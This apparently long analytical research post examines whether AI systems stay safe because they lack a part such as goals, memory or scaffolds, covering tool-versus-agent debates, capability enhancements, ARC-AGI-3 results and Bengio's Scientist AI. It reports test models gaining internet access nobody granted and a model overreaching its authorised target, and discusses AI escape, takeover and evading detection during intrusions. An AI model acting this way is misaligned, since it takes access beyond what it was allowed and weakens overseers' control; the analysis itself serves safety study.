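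Five years later, 80% looks too low. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the best model in the world at using a computer, and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with more confidence in its judgment. It is less clear that GPT-6 Astra understands power the way Carlsmith described, but the premise is only about the incentives.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would recommend adding the missing part. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer than anything else they own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might do this indirectly, by having people constantly consult the tool and follow its advice.

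A commenter replied that one could tell the tool to do a finite job and stop. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan may be one that turns it into an agent. The commenter was not persuaded, and pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps can't propose itself as the driver because it searches only routes, whereas a language model can propose anything that people can write down. In Veedrac's story, for example, a text model suggests the script that lets it act. In practice, people hardly needed the suggestion, because they were trying to turn models into agents before any model was good enough to recommend it.

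Rohin Shah accepted that developers would probably build goal-directed systems by default, but he doubted that they had to. The commercial argument shows only that a person and an AI together must pursue a goal, and the person could hold the goal. Someone might set the AI a task each morning and have it plan no further than the evening. Shah did not claim that this would be safe, since very powerful planning over a single day could do plenty of damage. An AI might also act by imitating a person, although to imitate someone pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar situation, it would probably have to do much the same reasoning as that person. Nobody could train an AI to be a chief executive by ordinary trial and error, because it would have to go through many whole careers. Whatever method does work may not give the AI long-term goals of its own.

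In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah added that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is a worse product, and hoped that people could convince all the relevant actors of the danger. Anyone relying on this would need to convince every one of them, since a few unconvinced companies are enough to create the danger.

### Customers, criminals and the system itself

Customers have added the missing part before developers did. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and about two weeks later a game developer published Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that let the model set itself subtasks, search the web and save files. In early April, an anonymous user ran a version called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked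 up nuclear weapons and posted a few messages on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal.

ChaosGPT was presumably a stunt, but it is strong evidence against the control reading, because within about three weeks of GPT-4's release people had given the model both a scaffold and a malicious goal. ChaosGPT did no harm because GPT-4 was not good enough, which also fits the reading that the system merely cannot do harm yet.

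The episode also shows why a catastrophe might not need an AI with goals. A person can supply two of the three properties in Carlsmith's argument, the planning and the understanding of power. The operator makes every strategic decision, including what to target, when to act and when to hide. The AI only has to do the technical work better than any team the operator could hire. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, had no goals, and people did all its planning. Gwern quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even an AI that only answers questions and works exactly as its makers intended would give its operator immense power.

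Even if the operator and the AI together still have all of Carlsmith's properties, it matters that the agency comes from the operator. A person can direct only a few systems at once and has to keep sending instructions, which investigators might find. But the danger could begin sooner, because nobody has to wait for an AI that can plan a campaign by itself.

A criminal already intends to do harm but may lack the other things needed to do it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, places each actor on a ladder, with the harm becoming feasible at the top. A state laboratory starts near the top and an amateur near the bottom, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts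 who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many people completed the practical work. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and models have improved since, but the result still suggests that materials and practice are harder to supply than instructions. They are even harder to supply for nuclear weapons, since no model can give an ordinary person enriched uranium. Hacking is the opposite case, because the whole operation takes place on computers.

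A thief mostly supplies access to the model. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring and with any scaffold that is free online.

Until recently, few people would have expected the base system to supply the missing part itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had gained internet access that it had not given them. This is an example of the case Sharkey and colleagues provided for, in which a system gets for itself something it was missing. OpenAI later built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the test covers only the kind of overreach that OpenAI already knew to look for.

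People can also give an AI system access by mistake. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an outside testing firm, told models they had no internet connection when a set-up error had given them one. Predictions about what people will choose to do don't cover such accidents.

### Veedrac's list against the present

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac gave the makers of an imaginary text model six reasons to feel safe: it had no wants; it had no memory and could not plan; it did not accumulate knowledge; it had no grounding in the real world; it knew too few particulars; and it was not robust. The list is a reasonable test because Veedrac wrote it in 2022 and chose reasons that sounded convincing then. A list written today would probably favour the parts that people have since added.

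Particulars, such as the date, the model's location and who it worked for, were the easiest to supply. Developers now put these in a paragraph of text that the model receives before each conversation. Web search supplied much of the rest. OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web by December 2021, before Veedrac's story appeared, and chatbots with search reached the public in early 2023. Search doesn't supply details that nobody has published, such as the layout of a private factory, so a model that needs those has to get them the way a person would.

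Grounding took only slightly more effort to add. The makers in the story relied on the training text never mentioning the model. That could not last once millions of people were writing about chatbots online and developers were training new ones on that text. Carlsmith had warned in 2021 that training on internet text is a poor way to keep a system from understanding its strategic situation. By 2025, coding agents were editing real files, running programs and reading the error messages, so their mistakes had consequences on an actual computer, whatever the model represented internally.

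In Veedrac's story, the model is limited to about ten seconds of coherent thought, by human standards, because one pass through the network can hold no more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) found that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, or about 90 to 240 times that limit. The comparison is loose because even a short answer takes more than one pass. Astra also solved so much of the test that the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

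The makers had also argued that the model would never learn to plan across many passes, because predicting other people's text doesn't reward that. They were probably right about prediction, but developers changed the training. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, companies sold models that they had rewarded for writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. In these chains, each output becomes part of the next input. Memory between conversations required only saving notes and loading them again, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2024.

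### The parts that took years

Robustness came much more slowly. In the spring of 2023, Auto-GPT had a loop, a notebook and a web browser, but it mostly repeated steps without finishing its tasks. People who said then that a scaffold did not make GPT-4 a working agent were right.

The research group METR has measured the change since. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. It puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is closer to what an employer would call reliable.

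| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Both figures have grown enormously, and the ratio between them has risen from about six to about fourteen. The highest estimates are unreliable because METR's tests contain relatively few tasks that the newest models fail, as METR (2026) acknowledged that January.

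The part that seemed to need only an afternoon's programming took nearly three years to work well, and most of the improvement came from better models. This supports the objection. But the federal rule on gun kits took about as long to get from publication to a Supreme Court ruling, so a government that waited for reliable agents before starting to write rules would have had none in force when the agents arrived.

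Learning on the job has taken even longer. Veedrac's makers relied on the model starting with the same knowledge every time, whatever it had worked out the day before. People get better at a job over six months, but a model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, and notes are a poor substitute because they preserve facts much better than skills. Developers also have reasons to withhold this ability. Retraining a model on new material can damage its old abilities, and a model that learns from its users also learns from the malicious ones. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it had so quickly picked up abuse on Twitter.

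Knowledge does accumulate between releases, though, because developers train each new model partly on the output of earlier ones. This takes months, and the developer can inspect what the new model has learned before anyone uses it.

Whether AI systems have wants, the last item on the list, depends on what counts as a want. Carlsmith pointed out that a system can plan towards a goal when someone gives it a task and have no goals the rest of the time. Agents in 2026 mostly fit that description. They also fit Shah's picture of an AI that gets its instructions in the morning and plans until the evening, since the best can now often complete jobs of about that length. Nobody has shown that commercial models keep goals of their own between tasks, but a goal that comes with a task may be enough to cause trouble. For example, the models in OpenAI's July disclosure were only trying to do well on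 a test.

By December 2026, developers had largely supplied four of the six parts. They had supplied the other two, accumulating knowledge and wants, only in a limited form. Six parts from one story are too small a sample to give a general rate. Developers built most of these parts into the successors of the 2022 model, and hardly anyone added them to that model itself. GPT-3 with the best scaffold of 2026 would still be a poor agent, so a person who called that file harmless because of what it lacked was probably right. The same claim about OpenAI's products in general would have stopped being true within a few years.

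### The forecast of 2012

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", arguing that practically all software could run as a tool and that such software kept becoming intelligent in surprising new areas. For about a decade this was a very good forecast. GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were the most general AI systems anyone had built, and they did nothing except answer when asked. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited him with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end.

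He wrongly expected caution to keep tools the default. Conventional wisdom, he wrote, holds that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before people are very sure it will be helpful, so he expected only shortsighted and greedy people to ignore it. But the largest AI companies released agents openly as products, and few people think to guard against a product launch.

Karnofsky had also unintentionally described how people would add the missing part when he suggested giving a tool more autonomy in collecting data by skipping human review of any step that had proved reliable. Coding assistants developed in much the same way. They first suggested single lines, then edited files if the user approved each change, and then ran for hours with approvals switched off. A commenter on Armstrong's post had asked how anyone could prevent this when every small step towards an agent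 "seems like a good idea at the time".

In 2012, both sides pictured an agent as a program that would maximise some parameter its makers had written down. The agents that arrived are built on language models, take instructions in ordinary English and usually interpret them sensibly. One participant in the 2023 discussion gave the example of a robot told to fill a cauldron. In a story from 2017, it is extremely hard to stop such a robot from going to absurd lengths, whereas one running on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron. This doesn't support the forecast that tools would be the default, but it does weaken Karnofsky's estimate that an all-powerful agent would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, since he was thinking of an agent that maximises a parameter.

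Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool was Google Maps, and he was right in 2011 that connecting it to a car would not be easy. Driving takes far more than a route, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix. But the idea appealed to Google enough that it had announced the project in October 2010, several months before Karnofsky wrote.

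## How large a jump one added part can make

A language model may gain much more from one added part, such as a web browser or a loop that runs it repeatedly, than a car gains from a route planner. If an easily added part can make a mediocre system excellent, people who test the system without that part learn little about what they will soon face. The objector's wait-and-see approach is reasonable if parts only ever make a small difference.

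### Converting improvements into training compute

The sizes of two improvements are hard to compare when they help with different things. Ten percentage points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller achievement than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements by estimating how much more computation, or compute, a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain.

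One survey sorts post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after a model's main training, into five kinds. A model can learn to use a tool, such as a browser. A user can improve the prompt, for example by including a few solved problems. A programmer can write a scaffold. A program can collect many answers from the model and choose the best. And a developer can prepare better data for fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples.

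The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train another model that, without the enhancement, matches the first model's score with it. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Both training runs have to be efficient, since waste in the larger one would overstate the gain.

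Toolformer is a fairly clean example. Its makers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Many of the figures are lower limits like this one, because nobody had trained a model that got the same score without the added part.

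| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
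| LATS (a scaffold that makes the model an agent) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements whose gains Davidson and colleagues could estimate improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and several matched a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A criminal gang could afford $500,000 and a keen hobbyist $5,000, though both would need access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Some enhancements cost more. For example, fine-tuning a model on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text took about 10% of the original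 compute.

A large gain on one test doesn't mean that a system has become more capable in general. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, the gain was over 3,900 on that task but zero on many other language tests. The first figure is so high because making a text predictor larger is a very poor way to teach it to follow instructions. The ratio therefore partly measures how poorly extra training would have substituted for the fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they put little confidence in any single estimate.

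They also found that the same part can do more for a better model, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a part being missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning typically helps large models more than small ones, and many enhancements do nothing until a model is large enough. A tester who adds a part to this year's model and sees no improvement therefore learns very little about whether the part will improve next year's model.

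### Reasoning training and better scaffolds

The survey came out before developers began rewarding models for long chains of reasoning. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much this training helped. The group fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute. It then used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, the first model with reasoning training, on a test of PhD-level science questions.

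Comparisons between other models and on other tests gave gains of roughly ten, although some were close to one and others close to 100. A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude suggested that about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer before it answered. Reasoning models did far better at competition maths but hardly any better at guessing where a photograph was taken.

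Reasoning training was more expensive than the earlier parts. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, it cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or around 20% of the cost of training its base model. DeepSeek published the finished weights, so outsiders didn't have to pay for the training themselves. Few would have spent that much on somebody else's model.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the strongest model in a basic loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold from any outside developer, on a set of real programming problems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in a basic loop had generally failed to match even the previous generation's best agent, so for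 a time a good scaffold improved results more than a new generation of model did. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, the test had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

A test by METR points towards the first explanation. Many people assumed that METR was underrating models by using simpler scaffolds than Claude Code and Codex, the elaborate ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two kinds by redrawing the test results at random many times and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's scaffold was a plain loop in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Claude Code beat it in 50.7% of the draws, about what would be expected if the two were equally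 good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of the draws. Quadrupling the amount of text that Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code barely changed its result.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from results for 18 models on eight tests. After allowing for price and the difficulty of each test, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. In some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They compare this to two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. But on one test of general assistants, the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

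The two results are compatible, because METR compared general-purpose scaffolds with one another, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a general-purpose scaffold with ones built for a particular test, which they warn may not work well elsewhere. It seems that a plain loop now gets most of what a strong model can do on software tasks, but that fitting a scaffold closely to one job can still add a lot. This is bad for defenders, since an attacker usually has one job in mind.

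Money can also be a missing part. AISI reported in 2026 that modest limits on an agent's computing during a test make it look less capable at hacking than it is. An attacker with a larger budget could get more from the same model and scaffold.

### One model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows a single part unusually clearly. Its simple games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the time that people had solved every game and that no leading model had scored as much as 1%.

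*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's November figures of 70.3% and 100% for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup adds memory by also keeping the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. The model got no hints about the games, extra tools or further training.

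OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software threw away the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

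The same part took the older model to 38% and the newer one to nearly 100%. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a partly private set, but it fits the pattern Davidson and colleagues noticed with larger models. Memory helped both, but GPT-5.6 Sol must have lacked something else.

The amount of reasoning also mattered much less once the model had a memory. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned only a little before each move, it scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. With maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. More reasoning had partly made up for the lack of memory, but it was an expensive substitute. The best standard run cost about $26,000, and the best adapted run cost about $19,000. Most missing parts cost money to add, but this one saved money, so customers would have a financial reason to use it.

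The jump in scores probably exaggerates the jump in ability. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, capping the score at 100%. A model that completed every level but took about a quarter more moves than the person would score only 63%. A forgetful player wastes moves, and squaring greatly increases the effect on its score.

A part can also raise a score without revealing anything about the model. Researchers at Duke University wrote software by hand for one of the games. With that software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on a game the researchers had not prepared for. Most of the intelligence in the first result came from the researchers, much as the user supplied the answer in Harding and Sharadin's example of the model that always outputs 57. Memory is different because it works for any game, and the model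 itself produced everything it remembered.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are equally good measures of what GPT-6 Astra can do "as it stands". The standard setup treats every company's model alike, which is fair for comparing them. But OpenAI uses both memory settings in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. A safety tester who used only the standard setup would have reported on a system that retained less information than the one customers were already using.

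### When the last of three abilities arrives

Memory made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra because the model was already good at everything else the games required. One added ability could make a similar difference to a harmful task. Suppose that breaking into a company's network requires finding a weakness, avoiding detection, and keeping track of the work for several weeks, and that the attack fails if any of these goes wrong. If the three are independent, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances.

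| | Finding a weakness | Avoiding detection | Keeping track | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability missing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | About 0.05 |
| The last ability arrives | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | About 0.86 |
| All three halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With one ability missing, about one attack in 20 succeeds, and people might reasonably call the system a poor hacker. With the last ability added, six attacks in seven succeed. If all three abilities had improved together, the success rate would have passed through one in eight on the way up, which would have given defenders some warning.

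The multiplication produces a jump only if the last ability arrives suddenly. Suppose the first two abilities stay at 0.95 while the third improves steadily, by 0.1 a year. The attack's chance of success then takes nearly eight years to rise from 10% to 80%. If all three improve together at that rate, the same rise takes less than five years, because the product of three growing numbers grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. A late ability therefore gives more warning than three that improve together, if it improves gradually. The worrying case is a part that somebody can switch on, such as a network connection or a memory setting.

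The result also depends on treating the three abilities as independent. They may not be, since a well-defended network might make all three steps hard and a neglected one might make them all easy. If each step had a 0.5 chance of success and all three always succeeded or failed together, half of all attacks would succeed instead of one in eight. The calculation also leaves out help and second attempts. A human accomplice could keep the notes, so that the weak ability never mattered. Or the system could retry the step it is bad at, which makes the weakness much less protective when failures have little consequence. If it fails 95% of the time but can try 20 times without anyone noticing, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and the whole attack then succeeds more than half the time.

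### The last piece of the puzzle

Some people have argued that AI could become dangerous with little warning even if it improves smoothly. An AI that could copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research might be able to take over the world, even if none of these abilities were far beyond those of the best humans. If a system has most of them, the next modest improvement may add the last one. A system that was safe only because it was incapable would then no longer be safe.

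Chess is often used to show how steady progress can reverse results. Chess programs have gained about 50 points a year since the 1980s on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Under the usual formula, a player about 380 Elo points stronger than an opponent is expected to score 90% against them. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore goes from scoring 10% against a grandmaster to scoring 90% in about 15 years. Someone who followed only the matches would have seen humans win easily for decades and then, fairly quickly, start losing easily.

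Fifteen years is a long warning, but other abilities have gone through the same range much faster. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.8% and 30.2% for two models in July 2026, and 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September. Part of the rise to 99.95% came from the adapted setup. Observers did see intermediate scores, but they had less than eight weeks to consider them.

People who make the puzzle argument accept that the pieces may arrive at different times, which would allow researchers to study a persuasive AI, say, before it could do anything else dangerous. But the longer the last piece takes, the better the others will be when it arrives. It is also unclear what anyone would do if they learned that an AI had become superhumanly persuasive. And the argument depends on people knowing what all the pieces are. If nobody thought to measure one of them, an AI could be one part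 short of being dangerous without anyone knowing.

The planning overhang is a case of this worry in which the last piece is a goal. If excellent planners already exist as tools, the first AI agent can consult one. Its early attempts to get its way could then be stronger than people used to expect, when they assumed the first agents would plan about as well as an unimpressive person. On this view, safety research that makes planners more reliable might increase the danger. Suppose it improves a model's plans from slightly worse than a person's to slightly better. People gain only a little, since they could already plan at a human level, but an agent that can't plan without the model gains the whole ability. The overhang matters less if, as Barak expects, many opposed agents share the same planner.

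Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued against expecting a sudden leap in a 2018 essay on how quickly AI would transform the world. He expected a slightly worse AI to exist before an extremely powerful one. He considered the possibility that a missing key insight would suddenly let an AI use raw power it already had, but he knew of no really good historical example involving a problem that many people cared about. Usually the insight had come long before anyone needed it, or in a weak form that people improved over many years. He also thought that evolution's success in producing human intelligence made it more likely that gradually improving simple ingredients is enough.

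Language models have so far mostly developed as Christiano expected. People were asking models to reason step by step in 2022, more than two years before OpenAI sold one it had trained to do so. Auto-GPT put GPT-4 in a loop almost three years before agents worked well. In both cases, a weak version of the part came early and then improved in public. METR's finding that an elaborate scaffold did no better than a plain loop also suggests that little planning ability was left unused, at least in software. But a particular system can still jump while the field moves steadily, as GPT-6 Astra did when it could keep its reasoning.

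Christiano's claim was also about the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A slow change by that standard could include many sudden changes in what one criminal or one company can do. His historical argument also relies on many people wanting the part and working on it. If everyone deliberately leaves a part out, there may be no weak early version to learn from.

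### Adding the part early or holding it back

People who agree that a dangerous part is missing can therefore disagree about when to add it. Some would add it soon, while the base system is weak, and others would keep it out for as long as possible.

The case for adding the missing part early is that weak systems fail in small and instructive ways. ChaosGPT, for example, was told to destroy humanity and achieved nothing. Suppose that, in the network example, somebody adds the ability to keep track of the work while the other two abilities are still at 0.3. About one attack in 12 then succeeds. When the other two reach 0.5, about one in four succeeds, and defenders can see the trend. If everyone waits until the other two reach 0.95, adding the same ability raises the success rate from one in 20 to six in seven.

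Christiano added to this case in 2023 by arguing that faster progress on language-model agents was neutral or perhaps good for safety. Such agents do much of their work in steps that people can read, which he thought was much safer than training one opaque system to do everything. He also argued that developers had put so little effort into agents that easy improvements were accumulating. If developers made some of these improvements early, fewer would remain to cause a sudden jump in ability once agents became valuable.

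Those who would hold the part back can reply that the abilities affect one another. Agents make money, which companies spend on training better models. Adding one part early may therefore speed up the others and bring about the dangerous combination sooner than if everyone had waited. Early failures may also lead people to underestimate the danger. Many people laughed at ChaosGPT, and some of them may have concluded that AI agents were nothing to worry about. Holding back also leaves more options open, because a developer can add a part later but can't recall a scaffold that thousands of people have copied. Defenders can use the delay to repair software, screen DNA orders and study the planner.

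The best policy probably depends on whether withholding the part would stop others from adding it. Suppose that adding it now would do 1 unit of harm and adding it later, to a much stronger system, would do 10. If q is the chance that somebody adds it later anyway, the expected harm from holding back is 10q, which is less than 1 only if q is below 10%. Over five years, q is 99% if a hundred independent actors each have a 1% chance a year of adding the part, and 5% if there is only one such actor. If defenders used the delay to halve the later harm, holding back would be better whenever q was below 20%, but it would still be worse with a hundred actors.

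By this calculation, trying to hold back loops and notebooks is mostly futile, because any competent programmer can write them. Control of a DNA laboratory or a weapons system is different, because few people can grant it and they can refuse. The calculation leaves out the benefits of useful agents, which would favour adding the part early, and the figures of 1 and 10 are only guesses. Someone who thinks the later harm could be human extinction would make the second figure far higher. That strengthens the case for adding a loop early, if somebody will add one anyway, but also makes keeping q low more urgent for any part that people can control.

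Developers can get some warning before release by adding the missing part in a laboratory and measuring what changes. ARC Prize did this with memory for a few tens of thousands of dollars. This works best for parts that the testers have thought of, and a laboratory can't reproduce everything that millions of customers will try. The test can also give the system real access to the missing part, as OpenAI learned when models it was testing reached the internet.

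## Leaving a part out on purpose

If a missing part makes a system safe, developers could build a powerful system without that part and make sure nobody can add it later. People who do this treat the gap as a design requirement, so they take the missing-part objection more seriously than most people who raise it. Researchers have developed the idea in most detail for systems that lack goals and systems that lack dangerous knowledge.

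### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published a sketch in May 2023 of an AI that would do science without acting in the world. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* objected that people with poor ethics could still do a lot of harm with it. Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave the full proposal for a system called Scientist AI. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio helps to run, is now trying to build it.

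The proposal defines agency by three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that labels photographs with the most probable label has no goal, unless someone makes it give one label double weight. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of that risk. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only output probabilities. Bengio and colleagues restrict both goals and affordances in case one of the restrictions is incomplete.

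Unlike Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI is not meant to look for a best action at all. One component proposes theories that would explain the data, and another averages over those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits).

The system gives the most weight to short theories that fit the data. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the system returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory of earlier queries.

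Human writing is difficult training material for such a system because people write to persuade, flatter or sell. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data so that "this drug works" becomes "the manufacturer said that this drug works". The system then has to judge separately how likely it is that the drug works. It should also learn why a manufacturer would make that claim, rather than learning to sound like the manufacturer as an ordinary language model does.

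A goal might still creep in during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that this is unlikely. Their main requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody reads its predictions, which rules out most reinforcement learning. They then prove a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

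R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small, mainly that serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which are unlikely to arise by chance. But nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The paper also specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

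The 2025 paper has a simpler argument against hidden goals. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" in a theory cut its weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate scheme would need many more than ten. This may overstate the protection, because the system has to predict people who make plans. Its theories must already describe planning, and a hidden goal that reuses this description might need few extra bits.

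Even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts. If publishing a poll prediction can decide a close election, either of two opposite predictions could come true once published, so the predictor in effect picks the winner. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which removes that influence from the calculation. Because people do read the answer, the researchers would also have a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer could do harm.

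### Asking it what to do next

Scientist AI's designers point out that a user could turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, feeding in the results and asking again. This is the one-command argument from the 2021 debate, applied to a different planner.

Raymond D, a critic on the forum LessWrong, thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. If someone trained a model only to classify chess moves by quality, the same model would become a chess player as soon as people labelled its outputs "moves".

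The loop doesn't even need to request a plan. It can list a few hundred possible actions, query the predictor for the probability of the goal after each one, and take the action with the highest probability. Choosing an action this way is the first step that Karnofsky's tool and agent shared, and an accurate predictor is ideal for it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a co-author replied that the danger depends on how training selects a system's outputs. The extremes are a system trained for years on a company's share price, which is almost certain to learn to manipulate the world, and one trained only on whether its answers are correct. A truthful oracle gives the same answer even if the user has decided to do the opposite of what it recommends, so the outcome changes. A powerful agent would predict the user's decision and change its answer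 to achieve its goal. The co-author granted that a feedback loop could, in principle, easily produce dangerous agency, but thought that asking for a single plan was much less worrying. Another participant was less sure, because many people would ask what code to put in their robot and then use it.

This reply refutes the claim that using an oracle's answers makes it as bad as any agent, but it doesn't stop anybody from building the loop. To prevent that, the 2025 paper relies on filters, security and law, and says that technical measures alone are not enough. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that access will have to be restricted. They hope a public version might be safe if users could ask only about facts and could not ask how agents would behave. The ban on questions about agents would block "what would an expert do in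 my position?", but users could still list actions and ask how likely some physical result would be after each. It would also block many questions in economics and medicine whose answers depend on what people do. Another copy of the system would have to catch any remaining harmful questions.

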